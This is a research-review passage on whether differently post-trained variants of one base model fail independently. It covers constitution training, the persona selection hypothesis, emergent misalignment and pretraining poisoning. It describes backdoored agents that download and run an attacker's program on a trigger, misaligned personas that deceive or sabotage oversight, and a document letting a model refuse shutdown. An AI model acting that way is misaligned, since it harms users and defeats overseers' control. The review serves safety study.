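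The public can help with the drafting too. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, researchers wrote the public's principles by asking people to vote on guidelines for AI behaviour, selecting some based on the votes, and grouping and rewriting them by hand. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that this process is a kind of majority rule. That also limits its use for making variants, since two large samples of the same public would probably produce similar documents.

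The next step is critique and revision. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a helpful-only model for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and it listed more than 35. A larger model with a principles document in its prompt then criticised the answer for breaking particular articles and rewrote it. After three rounds, the researchers paired the original request with the final answer, which was a refusal, and used such pairs for supervised training. The pairs don't include the document, so it influences the trained model only through the revised answers.

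A model with the document in its prompt can also supply the AI feedback described earlier, in place of human ratings.

Another method is distillation, which trains a student model to answer as a teacher model does. Maiya and colleagues gave the document to the teacher but not to the student, then used DPO to train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The student then generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

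Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used the same model as teacher and student. The student answers a prompt *x* without the document, and the teacher, which has the document *c* in its system prompt, scores each token *y*ₜ of the answer. Training uses the difference

log π_student(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) − log π_teacher(*y*ₜ | *c*, *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

where *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer so far. If the difference is positive, the token becomes less likely, and if it is negative, more likely. If training succeeds completely, the student answers as the original model would with the document in front of it. Each variant is therefore an approximation of one model's interpretation of a document. If that model would commit the same deception under two different documents, both variants will learn to commit it.

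### Four ethical documents, one starting model

The experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues comes closest to testing this part of the strategy. They trained variants of one helpful-only Mistral-7B on four documents of ten articles each. In the consequentialist document, whether an act is right depends on its outcome. The deontological document forbids certain acts whatever the outcome. The virtue-based document tells the model to aim for its own rational excellence, and the subordinate document tells it to carry out goals set by humans.

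Each variant learned from 1,000 samples, half of them ordinary helpful responses and half responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many topics for the "broad" variants and only harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" ones. Each of the twelve variants then responded to 240 harmful requests, five times each. The table shows the percentage of responses that another model judged harmful, which was 92.1% for the helpful-only model.

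| Document | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtue-based | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Apart from the subordinate document, the choice of document mattered less than the choice of training topics. Results for the other three documents are within 5 points of each other in every column, while switching from broad training to training on harassment alone raised the harm rate by 11 to 20 points.

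All the narrow variants generalised to topics they had not been trained on. The researchers removed requests about chemical and biological weapons from the harassment data, yet the harm rate on such requests fell from 98% to between 32% and 44%. For the variants trained on illegal acts, the harm rate on misinformation fell from 91% to between 13% and 29%. The researchers did not compare these variants with one trained on plain refusals without a document, so much of the drop could come from a general tendency to refuse.

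The variants also had somewhat different weaknesses, which is the kind of difference a mixed portfolio needs. After training on harassment alone, the virtue-based variant did worse than the consequentialist one on chemical and biological weapons (44% harmful versus 32%) but better on misinformation (9% versus 19%).

Del Pinal and colleagues report only the failure rates for each category, so it is unclear whether the variants failed on the same prompts. The rates do allow a rough estimate of how often the two variants just compared would both fail. The estimate is 4.1% if their failures were independent across all 240 requests and 5.3% if they were independent only within each category. The second figure is higher because some categories are hard for both variants. The same rates are compatible with joint failures of up to about 16%. The true figure may well be above 5.3%, since the earlier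 jailbreak study found that models from one base failed on almost the same prompts when only the order of their safety data differed.

Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. The same larger model wrote the revised answers for all four documents, which may have made the variants more alike. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition, so nobody knows how much two runs with the same document would have differed.

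### Fifteen documents about risk

Dhoot and colleagues wanted to instil a disposition that might make a misaligned AI less dangerous. An AI that dislikes gambling with its resources might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of attempting a risky rebellion. The researchers' documents describe an agent that values a gain of *x* dollars at

*u(x)* = −e^(−0.01*x*)

A risk-averse agent that values a coin flip for $100 at about $38 should prefer a certain $40 to the flip. But it should give up a certain $5 for a 75% chance of $600, so a model that avoids every risk has also failed to match this agent.

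Twelve documents described this same agent but varied in how many worked examples they included, whether they described an identity ("I am risk-averse") or a procedure to follow, and whether they listed values of *u*. Three control documents described a risk-neutral agent, a risk-seeking agent and the keeper of a small town's mineral collection. The researchers put each document in the system prompt of two Qwen and two Gemma models, and separately distilled it into each model. They also trained three baselines on the test's format, in which a model picks from a menu of gambles. One baseline learned from worked answers, another from worked answers that included ties, and the third from preference pairs. Distillation used only open-ended situations with no menus.

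The table shows how often the models chose the option that was right for the intended agent, averaged over three sets of menus. It uses the best of the twelve documents and the best of the three baselines for each model.

| Model | Before training | Document in the prompt | Document distilled | Best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 85% | 54% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 86% | 39% | 43% |
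| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 87% | 86% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 88% | 91% | 89% |

All four models could follow the document when it was in the prompt, but the Qwen models learned much less of it through distillation. A developer who starts from an unsuitable model might therefore write several distinct documents and still end up with nearly identical variants.

The researchers then changed the format by hiding the choice inside a larger piece of work, asking for a tool call, replacing the probabilities with words, or having the model divide a budget. On these tests, the distilled Qwen models averaged 90% and 95%, and no Qwen baseline exceeded 57%. The best Gemma baselines did better than the distilled Gemma models, scoring 85% against 77% for the smaller model and 83% against 75% for the larger.

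Gemma-4-31B had the best score in the table, but it had not learned the behavior the document describes. The document describes an agent that is "risk-averse, not timid" and that writes out its calculations. When the trained model had to divide a budget, it never put anything into the gamble, and it usually answered in about two tokens. In a separate test, it turned down all 64 gambles that the intended agent would accept, although it accepted every one when the document was in its prompt.

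### Does a document change conduct or only declared values?

A different document could change a variant's behaviour in situations the text never mentions, or only what the variant says about its values. In 2025, C3AI noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained with such a document follows a specific principle in it. Later experiments give some support to both possibilities.

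The first argument for deep change is that trained characters hold up well under pressure. Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models on eleven characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, then told the models to stop role-playing and respond as their real selves. A classifier could still identify the intended character more reliably, on average, than when the researchers had used a system prompt or steered the model's internal activity to produce the character.

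Another experiment tested which traits a model adopts when it has a choice. The model was told to take on one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and another model guessed the choice from its answers. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the "loving" document. On traits like these, the document largely overcame differences between models that three companies had pretrained separately.

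A document can also affect answers on subjects it does not cover. The mineral collector's document contains nothing about wealth, yet it changed the rate of answers that the test counts as wealth-seeking by 12 to 23 percentage points in all four models in the risk study. None of the twelve risk-averse documents caused as large a change. The direction of the change is hard to interpret, because the score should rise with wealth-seeking but the document written to make a model acquisitive lowered it. One possible explanation for the change is the persona selection hypothesis, according to which post-training brings out a whole character that the base model has already learned to simulate.

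One reason to think the variants differ only superficially is that they can make the same decision when given the same request. Del Pinal and colleagues found that all four of their documents led to a refusal to help ruin a co-worker's reputation, with four different justifications. Maiya and colleagues describe their method as changing "manner over content". When asked where to buy steroids, their sarcastic, poetic and protective models all declined, each in its own style.

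The four ethical documents changed the models' stated values far more than they changed refusals. After broad training, the consequentialist variant agreed with 82% of utilitarian statements and the deontological variant with 16%, compared with 61% for the helpful-only model. On harmful requests, these two variants differed by only 1.5 points. The choice of tests partly explains this contrast, because the documents differ on utilitarianism but all contain reasons to refuse harmful requests.

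Some declared values did not shift as intended either. The subordinate variant agreed with only 33% of statements about deferring to authority, fewer than any other broad variant, but it disagreed with just 5% and took no position on most of the rest.

The risk experiment compares what models say with what they choose more directly. In Qwen3.8-27B, the six documents that described an identity raised agreement with risk-averse statements from 53% to an average of 95%, while the six that described procedures raised it to only 66%. When choosing between gambles, the identity group made the intended choice 34% of the time and the procedure group 30%, up from 19% before training. A developer who relied on the statements would have overestimated how much the two groups differed in their choices.

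The menu test may understate how much these models had learned. Its system prompt told them to think briefly and not to explain their calculations, which conflicts with documents that require written calculations. In the new formats, without that prompt, the best of these variants made the intended choice 95% of the time, compared with 39% on the menus. But the original model chose correctly on 86% of the menus when it had the document in its prompt, so the instruction to be brief cannot fully explain the low menu score. The trained models had the disposition, but whether they acted on it seems to have depended heavily on the setting.

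On balance, the evidence suggests that documents can change a model's behavior as well as the values it states, though not always in the way the document describes. Every model in these experiments had 31 billion parameters or fewer, and the four-document study used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. None of the experiments put a model in a situation where deceiving its overseers would help it.

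### Differences in values and differences in failures

The strategy depends on the variants having different unintended failures, and giving them different values does not guarantee this. For example, two principles documents might give different rules for when to break a promise but both prohibit lying to the developer. The strategy would then depend on whether the two variants lie to the developer in the same situations.

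The harm rates in the four-document study are mostly evidence about unintended failures, since all the documents led to refusals in training. However, some of the subordinate variant's extra harmful answers may come from following its document, which tells it to obey lawful and reasoned commands.

In the risk study, the twelve documents made the models more risk-averse, but also more willing to take a smaller reward now instead of a larger one later. This side effect appeared in 47 of the 48 combinations of document and model. In Qwen3.8-27B, the preference for the earlier reward rose from 33% to an average of 72%. The side effect could come from the disposition itself, since a dislike of risk might lead naturally to impatience. Rewording the document did not remove the effect. Changing the document's content made more difference, as the risk-neutral document lowered the preference in three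 of the four models.

Documents with different content can also have the same side effect. Maiya and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B on a document about telling hard truths for the good of humanity and one about gentle love for all living beings. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the first document and 47.4% with the second. The researchers considered only the malicious character's losses notable, but these two drops are several times the reported margins of error. The drops were smaller in Llama and absent in Gemma, so the starting model seems to have contributed, and the shared teacher and training prompts may have too.

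Making the documents more different can also introduce new risks. The virtue-based document has the model judge every instruction for itself, treat its own flourishing as its ultimate good, and refuse a shutdown meant as humiliation. The variant trained on it had the lowest harm rate after broad training, but the study did not test its response to shutdown. If a developer added such a variant to a portfolio and it later resisted shutdown, it might only be following its document. It would be safer to keep the rules on honesty and human oversight the same in every document and vary the rest. The experiments do not show whether varying the rest would be enough to make violations of the shared rules less correlated.

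A first test would need little compute. Del Pinal and colleagues gave all their variants the same 240 requests, so researchers could calculate the failure correlation for every pair of documents from a record of which requests each variant failed. Training several models on each document with different seeds would provide the missing control. The original models took a few hours in total to train on one A100 GPU, and generating their test answers took roughly another 5 to 10 hours. The result would apply only to refusals by a small model, but it would show whether changing the document makes failures any less correlated than changing only the seed does.

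## Misaligned personas latent in a shared base

If a principles document can bring out a character that the base model can already simulate, other training can bring out characters the developer doesn't want. Variants of one base model start with the same set of good and bad characters. How much this threatens the strategy depends on how easily a bad character becomes dominant, and on whether it would do so in every variant at once.

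### The persona selection hypothesis

According to the persona selection hypothesis, post-training selects and refines one of the characters that the base model can simulate. These include real people, fictional characters and AI systems from the pretraining text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the selected character the Assistant and argue that users interact mostly with it.

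Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Other evidence comes from models' internal activity, where researchers have found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

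On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. In its strictest form, the hypothesis treats training as a Bayesian update:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) · P(answer | character)

Suppose a base model gives 90% probability to a conscientious assistant, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. It then trains on a subtly harmful answer to a medical question, which the three characters would give with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 50%. The malicious character's probability rises from 1% to 65%. Real training moves a model much less per example, but the arithmetic shows how a narrow set of bad answers could change a model's whole character.

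The hypothesis predicts that different recipes can produce quite different assistants from one base, because they supply different evidence. It also predicts that the variants will share whatever that evidence leaves open, such as the odds between a conscientious character and a malicious one that behaves well whenever it might be caught. If no recipe contains examples that distinguish the two, the malicious one's odds stay at 1 to 90 in every variant. Marks and colleagues consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong for the available evidence, so variants should tend to follow this pattern but may not always do so.

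### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model misaligned in unrelated areas. In the original 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that this did not happen when the code was secure, or when the user wanted insecure code for teaching. The second control fits the explanation that training changes the model's picture of who would write such code, since a teacher might write it on request but only a careless or malicious programmer would slip it in. This result is hard to explain if the code itself causes the misalignment.

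The original effect was weak in open models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made it much stronger with three new datasets, which paired innocent questions with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. They asked the trained models eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

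| Model | Training | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | Insecure code | 6% |
| Qwen-32B | One of the three advice datasets | 18% to 39% |
| Qwen-14B | Advice data, all weights trained | Up to 36% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Advice data, all weights trained, three passes | 10% |
| Qwen-14B | Advice data, one very small adapter | 9.5% to 21.5% |

The models gave misaligned answers well outside their training topic. For the model trained on extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport. The adapter in the last row changed one weight matrix in one of the model's 48 layers, and could add only one direction to the model's activations. If such a small change can misalign a model this broadly, the model probably had most of what the misaligned behaviour requires before it was fine-tuned.

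The effect also appears in the rows where all the weights were trained, which is evidence against the common objection that adapters cause it. According to this objection, a model that can change only slightly may have to learn a crude, general badness instead of a specific bad habit.

### Whether different bad data lead to the same place

If several harmful datasets all activate the same thing inside a model, that thing is a candidate for a common-mode failure. Researchers look for it by recording a model's internal activity, which at each layer is a long list of numbers. They average the activity over misaligned answers and subtract the average over aligned ones:

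*v* = mean(activity, misaligned answers) − mean(activity, aligned answers)

The result is a direction that tends to produce misaligned answers when added to a model's activity and to suppress them when removed. A 2025 companion study to the work on advice datasets reported that models trained on different datasets had nearly the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the cosine similarities as mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

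Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the overlap extends to the parts of the network that produce the misaligned answers. They trained one small Qwen model separately on the three advice datasets and ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between words, by how strongly each pushed the model in its misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from before the harmful training. Misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. Replacing random heads had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, and they measured the directions on answers written by the medical model, which may have made the three models look more alike.

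*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar overlap in the weights. Removing weights identified from one harmful domain often reduced the emergent misalignment caused by later training on another.

But the convergence has limits. Li and colleagues pointed out that the three advice datasets share a format, and repeated the comparison with data in other formats.

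| Starting model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same tastes written as code | −0.12 |

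Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. The insecure-code and medical-advice models had the same starting point, so models can share one and still become misaligned in different ways.

Li and colleagues also found that the misalignment was strongest on prompts resembling the training data. They measured resemblance using the model's internal activity before any harmful training, and it correlated with later misalignment at an average of 0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This is mildly encouraging for the strategy, because two variants misaligned by different data might be at their worst on different prompts. However, the researchers did not measure how often two models failed together.

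They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from training data rather than a switch to an evil persona, partly because models told to act evil did not show the same link between resemblance and misalignment. But that link ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive across the four models tested, so its average of nearly zero is weak evidence. The persona hypothesis also doesn't require one universal evil character. A model could represent a reckless doctor and a saboteur as separate characters, each most active in different conversations.

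### Features that represent bad characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) looked for such characters in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into features, each ideally standing for one concept. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed part of its pretraining text, then checked which of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features became more active after GPT-4o was trained to give incorrect advice.

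Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The researchers called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature, because the pretraining text that activated it most strongly was usually speech by morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

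The feature was also active in some models that seemed fine. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active than before, though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad data reached some level between 25% and 75%. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0%, but the feature was more active in it, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. A developer who compared variants only by their answers could miss that the same misaligned persona was becoming more active in several of them.

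*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. The most striking result came from a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on good advice, which almost never gave misaligned answers. Turning up one feature, which normally responds to users trying to unlock an "evil" mode, made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The misaligned persona was therefore available in a well-behaved model, and turning the feature up far enough brought it out.

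The study did not find a single misaligned persona common to all the models. Only a fifth of the features the researchers tested could misalign a model. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest produced megalomania, rigid moralising about gender and calls for mass mobilisation. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably misalign the models, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from them did. The documents were only a stand-in for the models' pretraining data, which the developers have not published.

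A single misalignment rate can hide these differences. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes more generally that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

### More stories about well-behaved AI

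If bad characters come from the pretraining text, a developer could try changing the text. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

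The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. One action, such as avoiding shutdown, was misaligned but useful for many goals. They wrote synthetic documents about the first set of scenarios but not the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
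| More about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| More about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Next, all four models received the same post-training on demonstrations and preference pairs. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set, and the model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 points to 25. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because behaviour that a model can clearly represent is easier to train away.

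This experiment varied the base and kept the post-training recipe fixed, which is the reverse of the strategy. It suggests that the base sets a starting level of misalignment that one recipe only partly removes. A developer might therefore gain more from improving the shared base than from adding variants, and could do so late in base training, because adding the good documents only in the last 1% gave most of the benefit. The evidence is limited because the models were small, the researchers trained each only once, the scenarios offered just two answers, and post-training included no reinforcement learning.

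In a side experiment from the same study, the extra documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment. The documents made good conduct the default, but a little harmful training could apparently still bring out worse behavior.

### Reachable and active personas

That result illustrates the distinction between reachable and active personas, on which the strategy's third premise depends. A misaligned persona is reachable in a variant if some trigger, such as a prompt, a small amount of further training or direct steering of a feature, can bring it out. It is active if it shapes what the variant does in normal use. A persona that is reachable in all the variants is a shared weakness, but it causes a common-mode failure only if something activates it in all of them together.

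If the same trigger can bring out a misaligned persona in every variant, then θ, the share of possible post-training runs that would fail in a given situation, is 1 for that trigger. How often the variants fail together depends on how often such triggers occur in use, and on θ for weaker triggers that are more common. Diverse post-training recipes could reduce the risk from the weaker triggers even if they have no effect on the triggers that work on every variant.

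For example, suppose a developer updates five variants with the same new dataset, part of which is harmful. The variants become misaligned if the harmful share exceeds 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%, respectively. At a harmful share of 40%, three of them become misaligned, whereas five near-identical variants with a threshold of 30% all would. At 75%, all the variants in both sets become misaligned. At 25%, two of the diverse variants become misaligned and none of the near-identical ones do. Spreading the thresholds therefore prevents some total failures but causes more partial ones.

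The nearest existing test of whether recipes change the threshold comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained a normal GPT-4o and a helpful-only version on the same demonstrations of bad advice, and both became broadly misaligned at similar rates. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers in two versions of the reasoning model o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The bad persona was therefore reachable under both recipes, but the recipe affected how strongly reinforcement learning brought it out.

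A persona's activity can also change quickly. After training on insecure code had misaligned a GPT-4o model, about 35 small steps of training on secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. The researchers didn't test whether the persona had become harder to activate or was only inactive.

An exploratory analysis from 2026 suggests that much of the change is in which character the model plays by default. Researchers recorded the activity of several open models playing between 48 and 200 roles, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The fine-tuning moved all the roles in roughly the same direction, even in a control model that stayed aligned. The more misaligned a model became, the further its assistant role had moved relative to the rest. With only three to five fine-tuned models per family, this is suggestive at best.

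### How to test the difference

An experiment to distinguish reachable personas from active ones would need one base model, many post-training recipes and a common trigger. Researchers could use, say, ten recipes with three random seeds each, and first measure how active the known persona features are in each of the 30 models on ordinary prompts. According to Marks and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works after post-training, so one set of features might work for all 30 models.

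The researchers would then apply the same trigger to every model in increasing doses, such as fine-tuning on data with 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% bad advice. At each dose they would record which prompts each model failed on and calculate the failure correlation for every pair. If models from different recipes became misaligned at the same dose and failed on the same prompts as models that differed only in seed, the recipes would have done nothing useful. If all the models eventually became misaligned but at clearly different doses, the persona would be reachable in every model, but the recipes would still make it less likely to be active in all of them at once. The four models that Del Pinal and colleagues trained on different ethical documents would be an inexpensive starting point.

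Published work on emergent misalignment can't substitute for this. It mostly fine-tunes one finished assistant on different harmful datasets, so the resulting models share far more training than variants that diverge right after pretraining.

The trigger would also need to vary, because resistance to one harmful dataset may not carry over to another. Gemma looked robust in Turner and colleagues' experiments, where a 12-billion-parameter version needed three passes through the data to reach 10% misalignment. But in Vetter and colleagues' study, the 27-billion-parameter version reached 35% after one pass through different medical data, the highest rate of the four models they tested. Li and colleagues found that writing the same harmful content as code instead of advice roughly halved the resulting misalignment on average. A developer who tested variants with only one dataset might therefore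 conclude that a variant resists misalignment in general when it only resists that dataset.

### Whether personas survive long reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that an assistant's behaviour comes from a character the base model learned. Marks and colleagues expect that this may become less true as developers do more post-training, because long reinforcement learning gives a model more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. In their example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to adopt whichever persona each user finds most engaging. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though no single persona had it as a goal. Variants trained with the same reward could all share this goal.

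There are already small signs that post-training affects more than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes. Although the model was completing the user's words, it gave 88% probability to the coin result that led to the task it likes and 1% to the other. Across many versions of this test, the base model mostly gave the two results about equal probability.

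Other evidence suggests that the persona picture can still hold after at least some reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona", though the reward was only a score, with no description of a character. Marks and colleagues also say that the hypothesis did not seem to become worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from researchers who find the hypothesis useful.

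## Poisoned pretraining data and traits passed between variants

The misaligned personas in a base model probably come from ordinary text, such as stories about villains. An attacker can also add harmful text to the corpus. This is a form of poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Attackers often use poisoning to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters, and behave normally otherwise.

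A backdoor planted during pretraining is the clearest case of a common-mode failure, because every variant inherits it. If the backdoor works every time and no variant's post-training removes it, all the variants misbehave only when the trigger appears, so comparing their answers never shows a disagreement. Poisoned data can also affect the variants without a trigger. If it teaches the base model that one brand of printer is better than another, every variant will recommend that brand, and a developer may take their agreement as evidence that the brand is better.

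### Which effects outlast post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data and were designed to produce one of four effects. They then post-trained the models on clean demonstrations and preference pairs, and compared them with models pretrained without the poisoned documents.

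| Intended effect | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Revealing the text of the prompt | Yes | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

The trigger still made the model produce gibberish when only one training token in 100,000 was poisoned. Without the trigger, the model wrote as fluently as a clean model, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

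The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may not grow with the size of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor that made the model output gibberish, although 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. A developer therefore can't count on a bigger corpus to dilute the poison. The researchers did not post-train these models, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a backdoor would last through post-training.

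In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the test to reinforcement learning. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 model from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then used clean demonstrations, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks to turn each into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to put where the agent reads it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which can easily appear in an ordinary request.

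The table shows how often the finished agents issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt containing the trigger.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In the largest model, the rate for the ordinary file path was 92.0% after the demonstrations, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the last two stages barely changed it. On prompts without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on capability tests. Testing the base model would not have helped much either, because its rate was low until the demonstrations taught it an agent's response format.

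These models are still far smaller than frontier models, and the backdoor produced one fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a subtler behaviour, such as adding hidden flaws suited to each piece of code, would be as persistent. A disposition to deceive would differ even more from what they tested.

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts issues the command also hides how often the backdoor works on a single attempt, which matters for this strategy. A model that issued the command in 8% of attempts on every prompt would score about 93%. If two such variants each made one attempt at the same request, both would issue the command 0.6% of the time, and exactly one would do so 15% of the time. Comparing variants could therefore reveal a backdoor that works erratically, but not one that works every time.

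### Whether some recipes remove a backdoor that others leave

Variants can help against a backdoor only if at least one post-training recipe removes it or weakens it much more than the others do. None of these studies post-trained one poisoned base model with several recipes, so the evidence comes from comparing stages of training and kinds of behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can resist safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made a model better at recognising its trigger, and this hid the behaviour instead of removing it. However, Hubinger and colleagues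 inserted these backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, not by poisoning pretraining data.

Zhang and colleagues got a more hopeful result for the one backdoor that safety training directly opposed, which made models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Ordinary safety training overwrote this behavior, possibly because the demonstrations included refusals of similar requests, whereas none dealt with gibberish. But the trigger still changed the models' answers, which often became incoherent, and the researchers suspect that a more capable model might have learned the backdoor properly.

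Clean training can also weaken a backdoor without targeting it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) started with coding agents that had a backdoor from earlier fine-tuning. The backdoor became less effective during training on clean demonstrations, before reinforcement learning began. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

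Recipes therefore plausibly differ in how much of a backdoor they remove. Suppose that on inputs with the trigger, one variant misbehaves 92% of the time and its sibling 8% of the time, independently. They would disagree on about 85% of those inputs, which a developer could then investigate. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger won't see the difference until an attacker uses the trigger.

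Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs to see how well the backdoors persist. This would be a good direct test of the strategy. A developer could teach the base model to answer a secret phrase with a line of verse, apply several post-training recipes and count how many remove the backdoor. Outside researchers could run a cheaper version on the poisoned base models that Zhang and colleagues planned to publish.

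Variants can also acquire the same hidden defect after they split from the base model, without any attacker. Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI, described an example in a 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. His team trained a model on cooking instructions that were normal except that the seafood dishes contained something poisonous. The model behaved well on most subjects but gave bad advice when a question involved the sea. When someone asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. If the post-training for five variants included that dataset, all five might have the same flaw, and a standard safety test would probably not include the questions about the sea needed to reveal it.

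### Traits that pass through unrelated data

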